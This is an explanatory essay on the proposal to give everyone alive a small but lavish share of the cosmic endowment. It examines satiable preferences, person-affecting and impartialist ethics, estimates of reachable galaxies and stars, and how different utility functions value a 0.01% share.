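# Satiable preferences and a generous share of cosmic resources for everyone alive

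## The proposal and the ideas behind it

If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes it practical to settle other star systems, people will have to decide how to use the resources of space. One proposal is to reserve a small part of the reachable universe for everyone alive when such AI arrives, enough to give each of them a lavish life. The rest would go to other ends, such as new civilisations, enormous populations of happy digital minds, or wilderness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a version of the idea in 2014. Since then, philosophers, AI researchers and bloggers have debated whether such a division would be fair, whether it could last, and whether living people would be content with it.

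The proposal is attractive because space contains so many resources that a tiny fraction of them might give living people nearly everything they want for themselves. If so, people who care mainly about the living and people who care about all the lives that space could hold might each get almost all of what they want. This depends on a physical claim about how much there is to divide and a psychological claim about what people want.

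### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any spacecraft could follow. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put it at 10^18 to 10^20 stars, assuming that self-copying spacecraft can travel at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilisation is in the way. Those stars could support about 10^35 ordinary biological human lives over the remaining life of the universe.

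If minds can run on computers, the number of lives is far larger, at 10^58 or more. That figure is based on at least about 10^85 computing operations, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's work. The roughly eight billion people now alive are about one in 10^25 of even the smaller, biological total.

### Satiable and linear preferences

A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. For example, someone who wants a warm house gains nothing from a second boiler once the rooms are comfortable.

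With a linear preference, twice the resources are always twice as good. A donor who wants to protect as many children as possible from malaria has a nearly linear preference, at least until every child who needs a bed net has one. The ten-thousandth net protects a child as well as the first did, and the donor always wants to protect more children.

Many wants fall in between and show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. The total value may still have no ceiling, since someone who benefits equally from every doubling of wealth gains less and less per dollar but always has a reason to want the next doubling. So it matters a good deal whether the value people get from resources for themselves eventually stops growing or only grows more slowly.

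### Why two moral views seem to collide over space

On a person-affecting view, benefiting existing people matters, but the fact that a new person would be happy is not in itself a reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the view in 1973 by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the strict form has consequences few would accept. For example, it leaves us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They expect weaker versions to have wider appeal, such as giving extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else. Some philosophers hold an asymmetric version, in which we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones.

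An impartialist view counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live. The form that matters most for space is the total view, on which adding good lives makes the world better. Someone who accepts it has a linear, or very nearly linear, preference over the cosmic endowment, because twice as many galaxies could support twice as many good lives.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the classic statement of what is at stake on the total view. Bostrom argued that advanced technology could sustain a very large population of happy people in the accessible universe, so every year of delay in developing it means the loss of the lives that would have filled that year. On plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large. He nonetheless concluded that a utilitarian should maximise safety, meaning the probability that colonisation happens at all, rather than speed. A delay of some centuries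 would take up only a tiny fraction of a period that could run to billions of years, while a catastrophe that ends humanity would eliminate the whole period.

Someone with a strict person-affecting view would not count most of this as waste, because the people who might have lived in an empty galaxy do not exist and so lose nothing. They would instead care whether people now alive can use the technology, which also affects when they want it. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that advanced AI might end biological ageing, so people who care about their own survival, or their family's, may want it to arrive soon enough to save them.

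Digital minds make the conflict sharper. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than a human can. They describe many ways in which digital minds might qualify. One could copy them in moments, house them using few resources, run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, and perhaps design them to feel pleasures outside the human range. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one person for a month could instead sustain ten digital minds for a year, so spending it on the person would provide one month of life instead of 120.

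Taken to its conclusion, each view leads to an outcome that is disastrous by the other's standards. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and let humanity perish, provided humans are of no further use. A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to create such beings, and implies a duty not to if creating them would harm people who already exist. An impartialist would then see almost all of the universe's potential going unused.

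Person-affecting and impartialist views may call for different amounts of resources, and the compromise relies on that difference. If living people's wants for themselves are satiable, a certain amount of resources is enough on a person-affecting view, and more adds little. An impartialist wants as much as possible, but loses only in proportion to what goes elsewhere.

### How the compromise developed

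Bostrom raised the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) while discussing whether to build an AI that works out what is morally right and then does it. If the AI concluded that the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains do not produce pleasure that efficiently, so we would probably all die. Bostrom was inclined to prefer that the AI convert "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still be converted to hedonium, so the preserve would take about one part in a hundred billion. It would hold civilisations lasting billions of years, in which humans and animals could thrive and perhaps develop into something beyond the human.

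The passage is more modest than some later versions of the proposal. Bostrom set the galaxy aside for "our own needs" and did not discuss how people would share it, or whether each living person has a claim to part of it. He also conceded that anyone who chooses the preserve is not putting moral permissibility above everything else, though he thought they could still be giving morality great weight.

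In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) disputed the claim that sparing the Milky Way would sacrifice little. He argued that the choice between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere but here affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to judging it. He imagined 10^24 beings flourishing in the preserve where there might have been 10^45 even happier ones. He thought that calling this loss small as a fraction of the universe was as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he objected to describing it as a choice that takes morality seriously.

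This objection is hard to answer if someone values welfare linearly and can choose freely between the two worlds, because they count the absolute loss, which is enormous. The objection is much weaker when nobody can choose freely. An impartialist may well face rivals who would block the impartialist's preferred use of the whole endowment. Conceding one part in a hundred billion is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about one part in a hundred billion. The case for the preserve is therefore stronger as a settlement between people who disagree than as one person's answer to what would be best.

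Bostrom and colleagues applied the idea to public policy in the 2018 version of their paper, which became a book chapter in 2020. They asked what governments and other actors with very different values should all want from a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human abilities. Part of their answer was that everyone alive at the time should get a share of the benefits, mainly for reasons of fairness. Building superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should share in the gains.

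An impartialist has no special reason to favor people who happen to be alive at the transition, but can accept that those who bore a risk deserve something for it. Bostrom and his co-authors added an argument from prudence. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives, so nearly everyone has a reason to favor a scheme that works like insurance. The same paper introduced epsilon-magnanimity, the principle that society should meet satiable values when this takes only a tiny fraction of all resources.

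Two years later Shulman and Bostrom put numbers on the compromise. Their split gives humans a very small share and super-beneficiaries nearly everything, and they judged it very good by both standards. They thought describing such a future was easier than getting a large and varied population of more capable minds to honour the arrangement indefinitely. One way to do that is to design most of the new minds to support it, but Shulman and Bostrom took seriously the worry that it is objectionable to engineer the consent of those it will bind.

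Around 2025 the discussion spread to blogs and forums, where the main subject became which living people would own what. In an essay from early that year, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed the fear that a few immortal trillionaires might permanently control most of the cosmic endowment. He gave several reasons to doubt this, including that governments might tax large fortunes away and that the world's 3,000 billionaires could hardly settle a galaxy of 400 billion stars without bringing other people along.

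Alexander returned to the subject in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who were afraid of falling into a "permanent underclass". He thought a few oligarchs were unlikely to capture everything, and that it would not be so terrible for everyone else if they did. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so Alexander joked that the worst case would be "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". The joke and the serious proposal both assume that a tiny part of a cosmic fortune is still a fortune. But the moon would be a gift from a rich man, while the proposal would give everyone a right to their share.

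Simon Lermen replied in January 2026, in *On Owning Galaxies*, that the whole conversation showed a lack of imagination. He wrote that property rights have always depended on someone's power to enforce them, and that a superintelligent AI would overturn the present system of power. Even an AI that served humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Alexander answered in the comments that companies might train AI to follow a written specification and the law, in which case the new economy could grow out of the old one and money might keep its value. Lermen's point about well-aligned AI counts against turning today's shareholdings into galaxies, but not against an equal grant to everyone alive, because that would be a new distribution.

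More detailed plans followed in 2026, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its creators offer as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Others doubt that anyone should be drawing up plans yet. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the present to the 1490s, when Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the Americas between them 15 months after Columbus's return. They had no maps, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. The post recommends agreeing first on what to rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators, because powerful groups may settle the rest in a hurry.

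### Wants that a generous share might not satisfy

A lavish share settles matters only if its owner then has little reason to want more, and five kinds of want make that doubtful.

Some people want rank. The value of a positional good depends on having more or better than others, so the owner of a private moon may be disappointed if a neighbour's is, in Alexander's example, 20% bigger. Others want irreplaceable places, and Alexander expects land on Earth, a non-replicable good because no more of its equivalent can be made, to rise sharply in value as humanity spreads. People may also want ever longer or more enhanced lives. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this want from the taste for luxury because a thousand galaxies could power about a thousand times as many years of experience as one. The desire for security may be just as hard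 to satisfy, because under what Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) terms "galactic anarchy", no common authority would protect a settlement's property or defend it from attack. Many people also have external preferences, which are wishes about the rest of the cosmos that no private estate can meet. For example, someone who wants distant galaxies left untouched will object to filling them with digital minds, however large their own share is.

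## Physical estimates of what a generous share would cost

How much those wants threaten the compromise depends partly on how many resources are available. Researchers estimate this by working out how far spacecraft could ever travel, then counting the galaxies within that distance and the stars in each.

### How far spacecraft could get

The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and it is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the density of dark energy never changes, and in the long run the distances between separate groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years. A spacecraft travelling to another galaxy has to cross the original gap plus the space added during the trip, and if the gap is wide enough, even light never gets across.

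Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated where that limit lies. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t, with a = 1 today. In a short interval dt, light covers a distance c dt, which is c dt / a(t) at today's scale. Adding these distances from now into the infinite future gives R = ∫ c dt / a(t). The total is finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, so each later billion years adds less than the one before. R is about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls the sphere with this radius the affectable universe, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can now see. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, put the limit at 16.6 billion light years.

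A spacecraft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light would, and volume grows with the cube of distance. A civilisation expanding at half the speed of light could therefore reach an eighth of the affectable universe, and at a tenth of light speed, a thousandth.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, considered what speeds might be practical for intergalactic probes. They imagined a 30-gram probe that could land on an asteroid, gather energy and materials, and copy itself. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probe, but it would have to carry its own fuel to slow down. They settled on 50% of light speed for probes that brake with nuclear fission, 80% for fusion and 99% for antimatter. Even with fusion, the case that needs the most energy, launching two probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the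 Sun's output. With 500-ton probes, their upper bound, it would take about 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is still very short compared with the journeys, so the energy used for launching hardly affects how much there is to share.

### Why the counts differ

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated far fewer galaxies than Ord did. The last column scales Ord's total of 20 billion by the cube of the speed.

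| Speed of probes | Galaxies reached, Armstrong and Sandberg | Galaxies reached at constant speed, from Ord's total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

At the lower speeds, most of the gap comes from whether the probes maintain their speed in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe that starts at half the speed of light ends up about 4 billion light years away. If it maintained its speed, it would get about twice as far, so probes could reach about eight times the volume. Ord assumes that spacecraft maintain their speed, either with continuous thrust or by stopping along the way and accelerating again.

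The two papers also use different galaxy densities. Armstrong and Sandberg started from 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord used a later estimate that implies about 400 billion. At 99% of light speed, Ord's higher density and longer reach each roughly double the number of reachable galaxies. His calculation gave 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounded to 20 billion because the number is so uncertain.

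Star counts are even less certain. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The online essay *If the stars were given out today* gets 2 × 10^21 by multiplying 20 billion galaxies by 100 billion stars each. Multiplying Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts by the same 100 billion gives 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 stars. The upper figure matches the one in *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Bostrom and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Sandberg, give 10^18 to 10^20, which looks like a cautious rounding of the same results. The estimates therefore differ more because of assumptions about probes and galaxies than because of any disagreement about physics.

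### Shares for 8.3 billion people

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. An equal division among 8.3 billion people would give each person about 4.6 × 10^16 watts, or roughly a quarter of the sunlight that falls on Earth. All of humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so each person would have some 2,300 times that much.

Capturing the Sun's output would take a vast swarm of mirrors and collectors around it. Armstrong and Sandberg sketched how automated factories could build one out of the planet Mercury. The factories would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy from each batch of collectors to launch the material for the next. They calculated that this process would consume the whole planet in about 31 years. They assumed that only a third of the energy would be usable, which would reduce each person's supply to about 760 times present world energy use.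 The swarm could let Earth's sunlight through with little loss, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of what the Sun emits.

Larger shares would still take only a small fraction of the endowment if it contains 20 billion galaxies and 2 × 10^21 stars. Giving one star to each of the 8.3 billion people alive would use about 4 of every trillion stars. Dividing the whole Milky Way, with its 100 billion stars, would give each person about 12. A 0.01% share of the endowment contains 2 × 10^17 stars, or about 24 million per person.

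| What living people receive | Each person's part | Fraction of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 4.6 × 10^16 watts | 1 star in 2 × 10^21 |
| One star each | 1 star | 4 in a trillion |
| The Milky Way | 12 stars | 1 galaxy in 20 billion |
| 0.01% of all stars | 24 million stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| One galaxy each | 100 billion stars | About 40% |

Counting galaxies understates the Milky Way's share of cosmic resources, because most galaxies are smaller. Ord estimates the starlight of the affectable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts, about a billion times the Milky Way's. By that measure, giving the Milky Way to living people would use about a billionth of the total.

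An impartialist could compare giving up a share with setting out later. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable every year, so giving up an average galaxy loses about as much as a four-month delay. Giving up one as bright as the Milky Way is like a delay of about five years. A 0.01% share would be like a delay of half a million years, though Ord thinks that even waiting millions of years might make little proportional difference.

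The absolute numbers are still large. The LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the steps behind Bostrom's estimate of 10^35 biological lives. The estimate assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is or could become habitable, that each such planet supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that a life lasts a century. That gives 10^16 lives per planet, and 10^35 for 10^20 stars. On the same assumptions, the Milky Way alone could support 10^26 lives. Someone who judges the loss in absolute terms, as Häggström does, will not find the fractions reassuring.

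Giving everyone alive a galaxy would take 8.3 billion of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, and an impartialist would lose about 40% of what they hoped for. Dividing all 20 billion equally would give each person 2.4 galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes would reach one galaxy for every two people, and their slowest would reach one for every 72. Ord's affectable universe has far too few galaxies as bright as the Milky Way for everyone to have one.

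The number of stars available also affects how much an equal division matters. *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars in proportion to people's present wealth. If only the Milky Way were available, people with less than $10,000 would get about a sixth of a star each on average, compared with 12 under an equal division. If the whole affectable universe were available, they would average about 3 billion stars each. That is over a hundred times what they would get if 0.01% of those stars were shared equally among everyone, though the wealth-based division would leave no stars for other purposes.

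### The cost in money

Bostrom and colleagues made a similar argument about income, asking how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of it to provide everyone with $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other goods. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, the payments would cost about $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6 quadrillion. The world economy in 2017 was worth $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, so it would have to become 50 to 75 times larger.

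That takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence.

Providing everyone with a comfortable income would not require leaving Earth. If energy use grew in step with the economy, an economy 75 times larger would need about 1.5 × 10^15 watts, less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Providing that income therefore depends on economic growth and the willingness to share the gains. Bostrom and colleagues add that once a state is rich enough, it may matter little whether it gives away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something.

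### What could change the total

These totals assume that humanity has no competitors. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, modelled civilisations that appear at random and spread in all directions at the same speed. They could already fill up to about 63% of the universe before it became implausible for humanity to have appeared this late in an unoccupied galaxy. This is an upper bound, and nobody knows how far below it the true figure is. Even at that bound, if the civilisations spread at 90% of light speed, the formula gives about a 70% chance that we would see none of them, because they would arrive soon after the light that would reveal them.

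If neighbouring civilisations reduced humanity's part to a thousandth of the affectable universe, or if probes never exceeded a tenth of light speed, humanity would still have 20 million galaxies. Giving everyone alive one star each would take only about 4 in every billion stars.

A generous share would take a larger fraction of all resources if people could never leave the Milky Way. Ord notes that a civilisation whose ships travel below about 0.2% of light speed might be unable to escape the galaxy's gravity. Giving each person one star would then take about 8% of everything, a loss that would certainly matter to an impartialist. People confined to the Solar System could not have private stars, but they could still each have a generous share of energy. 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each person about 4.6 trillion watts, nearly a quarter of what all of humanity uses today.

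The cosmology might also be wrong. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1. Ord explains that if w were between −1 and −1/3, expansion would still accelerate and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. There would be no such limit if w were above −1/3. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

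*Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), a review of recent measurements from a large galaxy survey, reports mild-to-moderate evidence that dark energy changes over time, well below the threshold for ruling out the standard model. In June 2026, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the acceleration is continuing. But according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of another major survey do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. Slower expansion would put more galaxies within reach, making a fixed share for living people an even smaller fraction of the total, but a collapse could cut short the use of those resources.

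### The wait for distant resources

Most stars in the cosmic endowment would take billions of years to reach, and a count of stars ignores that delay. According to Ord, spacecraft travelling at a constant speed would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies they could ever reach and 100 billion years to reach 99%, compared with the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years.

Even a 0.01% share amounts to 2 million galaxies. At the average density of galaxies, the nearest 2 million extend about 800 million light years from Earth, so people would have to live, or survive in some kind of storage, for at least 800 million years to take possession of the farthest ones.

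People who stayed at home would never benefit from most of the endowment. Olson showed that if a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, no signal from seven-eighths of the volume it settles can ever reach the home galaxy, because by the time the settlers arrive, the distance back is too great for light to cross. Ord estimates that only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a round trip, which is fewer than the number of people alive. Even if impartialists gave up every claim, there would not be enough galaxies for every living person to receive the output of a whole one at home.

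Many of today's stars will have burned out by the time anyone reaches them, and a larger proportion of those left will be small, dim red dwarfs. New stars will keep forming, though, and the smallest can burn for trillions of years. Ord thinks the lost light might hardly matter. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can convert 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilisation that learned to do this could get much more energy from the remains of dead stars than it had lost by arriving late, but one that could only collect starlight could not make up the loss.

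Digital minds might benefit from waiting to use their share, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years a given amount of energy could do a trillion times as much computing as it can now, if hardware can work reliably in such cold. Other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. If it is real, an owner who waited could get more computing out of one star than they could get out of a billion stars now. Someone who wants to use their share in the next few centuries can draw only on the Sun and the closest stars.

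## The theoretical argument from diminishing returns

For a division of the cosmic endowment to come close to ideal on both a person-affecting and an impartialist view, five premises have to hold:

1. The endowment is finite, and a minute fraction of it could give everyone alive a lavish life.
2. Living people's wants for themselves are satiable, so a lavish life is nearly as good for them as anything more resources could buy.
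3. On an impartialist view, losing a minute fraction of the resources means losing about the same fraction of the value.
4. The two sides compete only for resources, and neither objects to what the other does with its part.
5. Both sides keep to the division once they have made it.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the argument with three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans and policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimated that C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view and may be over 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective.

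One way to interpret these percentages is to imagine that the two sides would otherwise fight, with the winner taking everything and the loser getting nothing of value. Impartialists then do better under C unless their chance of winning is above 99.99%, and living people do better under C unless theirs is above 90%. Both sides therefore gain from C if living people's chance of winning is between 0.01% and 90%. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, before anyone knows who will prevail, it makes sense to reduce the chances of both A and B to make C more likely.

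### What an impartialist gives up

The 99.99% estimate is the more secure of the two, but it requires a finite endowment, since taking 0.01% of an infinite amount would leave just as much as before. *Limits to Value* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) points out that cosmologists disagree about whether the whole universe is finite, but that the reachable part is finite under every possibility the paper discusses.

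The estimate hardly changes if value is not exactly proportional to resources. If value grew with the square of resources, perhaps because a larger civilisation could achieve things that a smaller one could not, losing 0.01% of resources would reduce value by 0.02%. Forethought, a research organisation, considers it very implausible that value grows faster than resources. If value grew more slowly than resources, the loss would be less than 0.01%.

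An impartialist has more reason to worry about how people would use the other 99.99%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and policy C easily qualifies if only resources matter. But the essay also discusses the possibility that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the achievable value. If so, an impartialist should give up another 1% of the resources to make it two percentage points more likely that the rest is used well.

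The estimate also assumes that people do nothing terrible with their share. If someone used the 0.01% to produce suffering as efficiently as others produced happiness, the total loss would double to 0.02%. On a view that gives suffering 10,000 times as much weight as happiness, that share would cancel out all the good in the rest of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include limits on the efficient production of misery in any compromise, even if the limits left humans somewhat worse off. They note that humanity can thrive without creating extremely bad lives.

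Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the total view gives no preference to goods that are nearby or arrive early. Impartialists could therefore accept faraway galaxies in the distant future and leave living people the stars they could reach soonest.

### Why super-beneficiaries barely change the fraction

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, and several depend on what welfare is. If welfare consists of pleasure, human minds are poorly suited to it, because boredom and habituation reduce our pleasures. We may also have evolved to feel pain more intensely than pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain, so extreme pain was more useful for reproduction than extreme pleasure. The designers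 of a digital mind would not have to copy this pattern.

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already satisfied. Other theories say welfare consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, and digital minds might have more of these than any human could. Human minds are also unlikely to be the best size for producing welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind as the mind gets larger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, while a few giant minds would do so if welfare grows faster.

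*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the research firm Arb Research, objects to counting rapid copying among the nine ways. It argues that copying could make digital minds far more numerous than humans but would not make any of them better at turning resources into welfare. The post also finds little evidence in the paper that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive, and suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it.

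The case for policy C does not depend on who is right about this. Suppose super-beneficiaries produce 1,000 times as much welfare per watt as humans. Each watt given to a human then produces 99.9% less welfare than it could have, but policy C gives humans only 0.01% of the resources, so total welfare falls by just under 0.01%. For example, if there are 10,000 units of resources and a human gets one unit of welfare from each, policy B produces 10,000,000 units of welfare and policy C produces 9,999,001.

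If super-beneficiaries were a million times as efficient as humans, the loss would still be just under 0.01%. It can't exceed 0.01% as long as humans do no harm with their share, because 0.01% of the resources could never have produced more than 0.01% of the value. But the absolute loss rises from 999 units to 999,999, so Häggström's objection grows stronger as digital minds become more efficient.

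### How much of what they want living people would get

The estimate that C is over 90% as good for humans has less support. The Arb Research post objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain it, and supposes that they had diminishing returns in mind. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted whether returns would diminish so sharply, since advanced technology might offer new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being.

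Economists represent how much someone benefits from resources with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount. Let c be a person's power supply divided by 100 watts, roughly what a human body runs on. Someone with c = 1 can barely subsist, and their utility is zero. If all 2 × 10^21 stars were split equally among 8.3 billion people, each person would get about 240 billion stars, or 9.2 × 10^37 watts if the stars are as bright as the Sun, and c would reach its maximum of 9.2 × 10^35. If living people received only 0.01% of the stars, each would get 24 million, and c would be 9.2 × 10^31.

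| Utility function | Utility with 0.01% of the stars | Utility with all the stars | Fraction of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/c | About 1 − 10^−32 | About 1 − 10^−36 | All but 1 part in 10^32 |
| ln c | 73.6 | 82.8 | 89% |
| c − 1 (linear) | 9.2 × 10^31 | 9.2 × 10^35 | 0.01% |

With the function 1 − 1/c, utility cannot exceed 1, and policy C is almost perfect for humans. But the function may flatten too early to describe real people. Humanity uses an average of about 2,400 watts per person, so c is 24 and the average person already has 96% of the maximum utility. Anyone with this utility function would have little reason to care about space.

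Under the logarithmic function, ln c, every doubling of resources adds the same 0.69 units of utility, so utility has no ceiling. Policy C, which gives humans 0.01% of the stars, provides 89% of the utility they would get from having all of them. That is slightly less than Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, and raising the share to 0.025% would bring it up to 90%.

The missing 11% is still a large gain in utility. Moving from 24 million stars to 240 billion multiplies a person's resources by 10,000 and adds 9.2 units of utility. Someone living on 100 watts would gain exactly as much by going up to a million watts, about 400 times today's average. People with logarithmic utility might therefore try hard to get more than a 0.01% share.

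With a linear function, policy C is far worse for humans than getting everything, because having all the stars would be 10,000 times as good as having 0.01% of them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves describe a want that could fit such a function. A digital mind with money could buy faster hardware and so fit more years of experience into each calendar year. At first, doubling the spending would nearly double the experience, although the cost would rise steeply near the limits of the technology. A living person who moved onto such hardware could benefit in the same way.

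Small departures from the logarithmic function change the result drastically. All three functions belong to a family in which the value of a little more c falls in proportion to 1/c^η. The exponent η is 0 for the linear function, 1 for the logarithmic one and 2 for 1 − 1/c. If η is 0.9, a 0.01% share gives people only 40% of the maximum. If η is 1.1, it gives them 99.96%. These two exponents would be hard to tell apart in data on present incomes, since a tenfold rise in income would reduce the value of an extra dollar to 13% of its previous level if η is 0.9 and to 8% if η is 1.1. The effect is much larger here because the difference accumulates over the 36 powers of ten between subsistence and an equal share of the universe.

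### Where to put the zero

The 89% result also depends on treating 100 watts as zero utility. Shulman and Bostrom note that adding a constant to someone's utility function doesn't change their choices, so choices don't determine where zero belongs. If z is the power supply, in watts, that counts as zero utility, the fraction of the maximum is 1 − ln(10,000) / ln(9.2 × 10^37 / z).

| What counts as zero | Watts per person | Value of a 0.01% share, under ln c |
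|---|---|---|
| Bare subsistence | 100 | 89% |
| Today's average energy use | 2,400 | 88% |
| An equal share of the Sun's output | 4.6 × 10^16 | 81% |
| One star each | 3.8 × 10^26 | 65% |
| The 0.01% share itself | 9.2 × 10^33 | 0% |

Whether zero means subsistence or an ordinary life today makes little difference, but the result changes a great deal if people can count on much more than that. In the example of two sides fighting over everything, the natural zero is what the losers end up with. People who expected to keep one star each even if they lost would turn down a 0.01% share if their chance of winning was above 65%. If losing meant bare subsistence, they would turn it down only if their chance was above 89%. So policy C appeals most to people who would otherwise risk ending up with very little.

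Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimum shares, and think the case for a minimum gets weaker as it rises. The lowest is enough to give everybody a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming more than human. The next is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or about 2 million stars. Everyone's shares together would take about 0.0008% of the endowment and, if utility is ln c with subsistence as zero, would give people 86% of the maximum. The highest minimum would put 10% of everything under the control of present-day humanity, with ownership spread widely. That is about 12,000 times as much, but it would raise people only 11 percentage points, to 97% of the maximum. An impartialist would consider the loss of a tenth of everything significant, but would hardly notice the smaller share.

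### Whether there is any surplus

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the cosmic endowment is so large that there is plenty to go around even if humanity wastes some of it. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, disagreed. She argued that if each individual has diminishing returns, anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should create more individuals until there is no longer so much to go around.

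A total utilitarian with a fixed supply of power would choose the number of people that produces the most utility per watt. If utility is ln c, this means maximising (ln c)/c, which is highest when c is about 2.7, or 272 watts per person. If utility is 1 − 1/c, each person would get 200 watts. Both results assume that a life is only just worth living at 100 watts.

If each person uses 272 watts, all the reachable stars could support about 3 × 10^45 people at a time, and the 0.01% set aside for living people could support 3 × 10^41. Each of these new people would have a utility of only 1, compared with 73.6 for someone with 24 million stars, but there would be more than 10^31 of them for every person now alive. On the total view, the resources in a lavish estate are therefore never spare, because they could produce more total utility by supporting new people.

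The objection is therefore strong against any total utilitarian who thinks that living people's estates involve no loss of value, but it does not raise that loss above 0.01%. The estimate of 99.99% already assumes that more resources always mean more good lives, which is why total value on this view grows in proportion to resources even if each person's utility levels off. Views that give extra weight to the worse off lead to a similar conclusion if they count creating a life as a benefit, since they too favour many modest lives over a few lavish ones.

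Other views are less affected. Someone who wants to maximize average welfare has no reason to add people at 272 watts to a population of star owners. A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to create the extra people, so the surplus remains.

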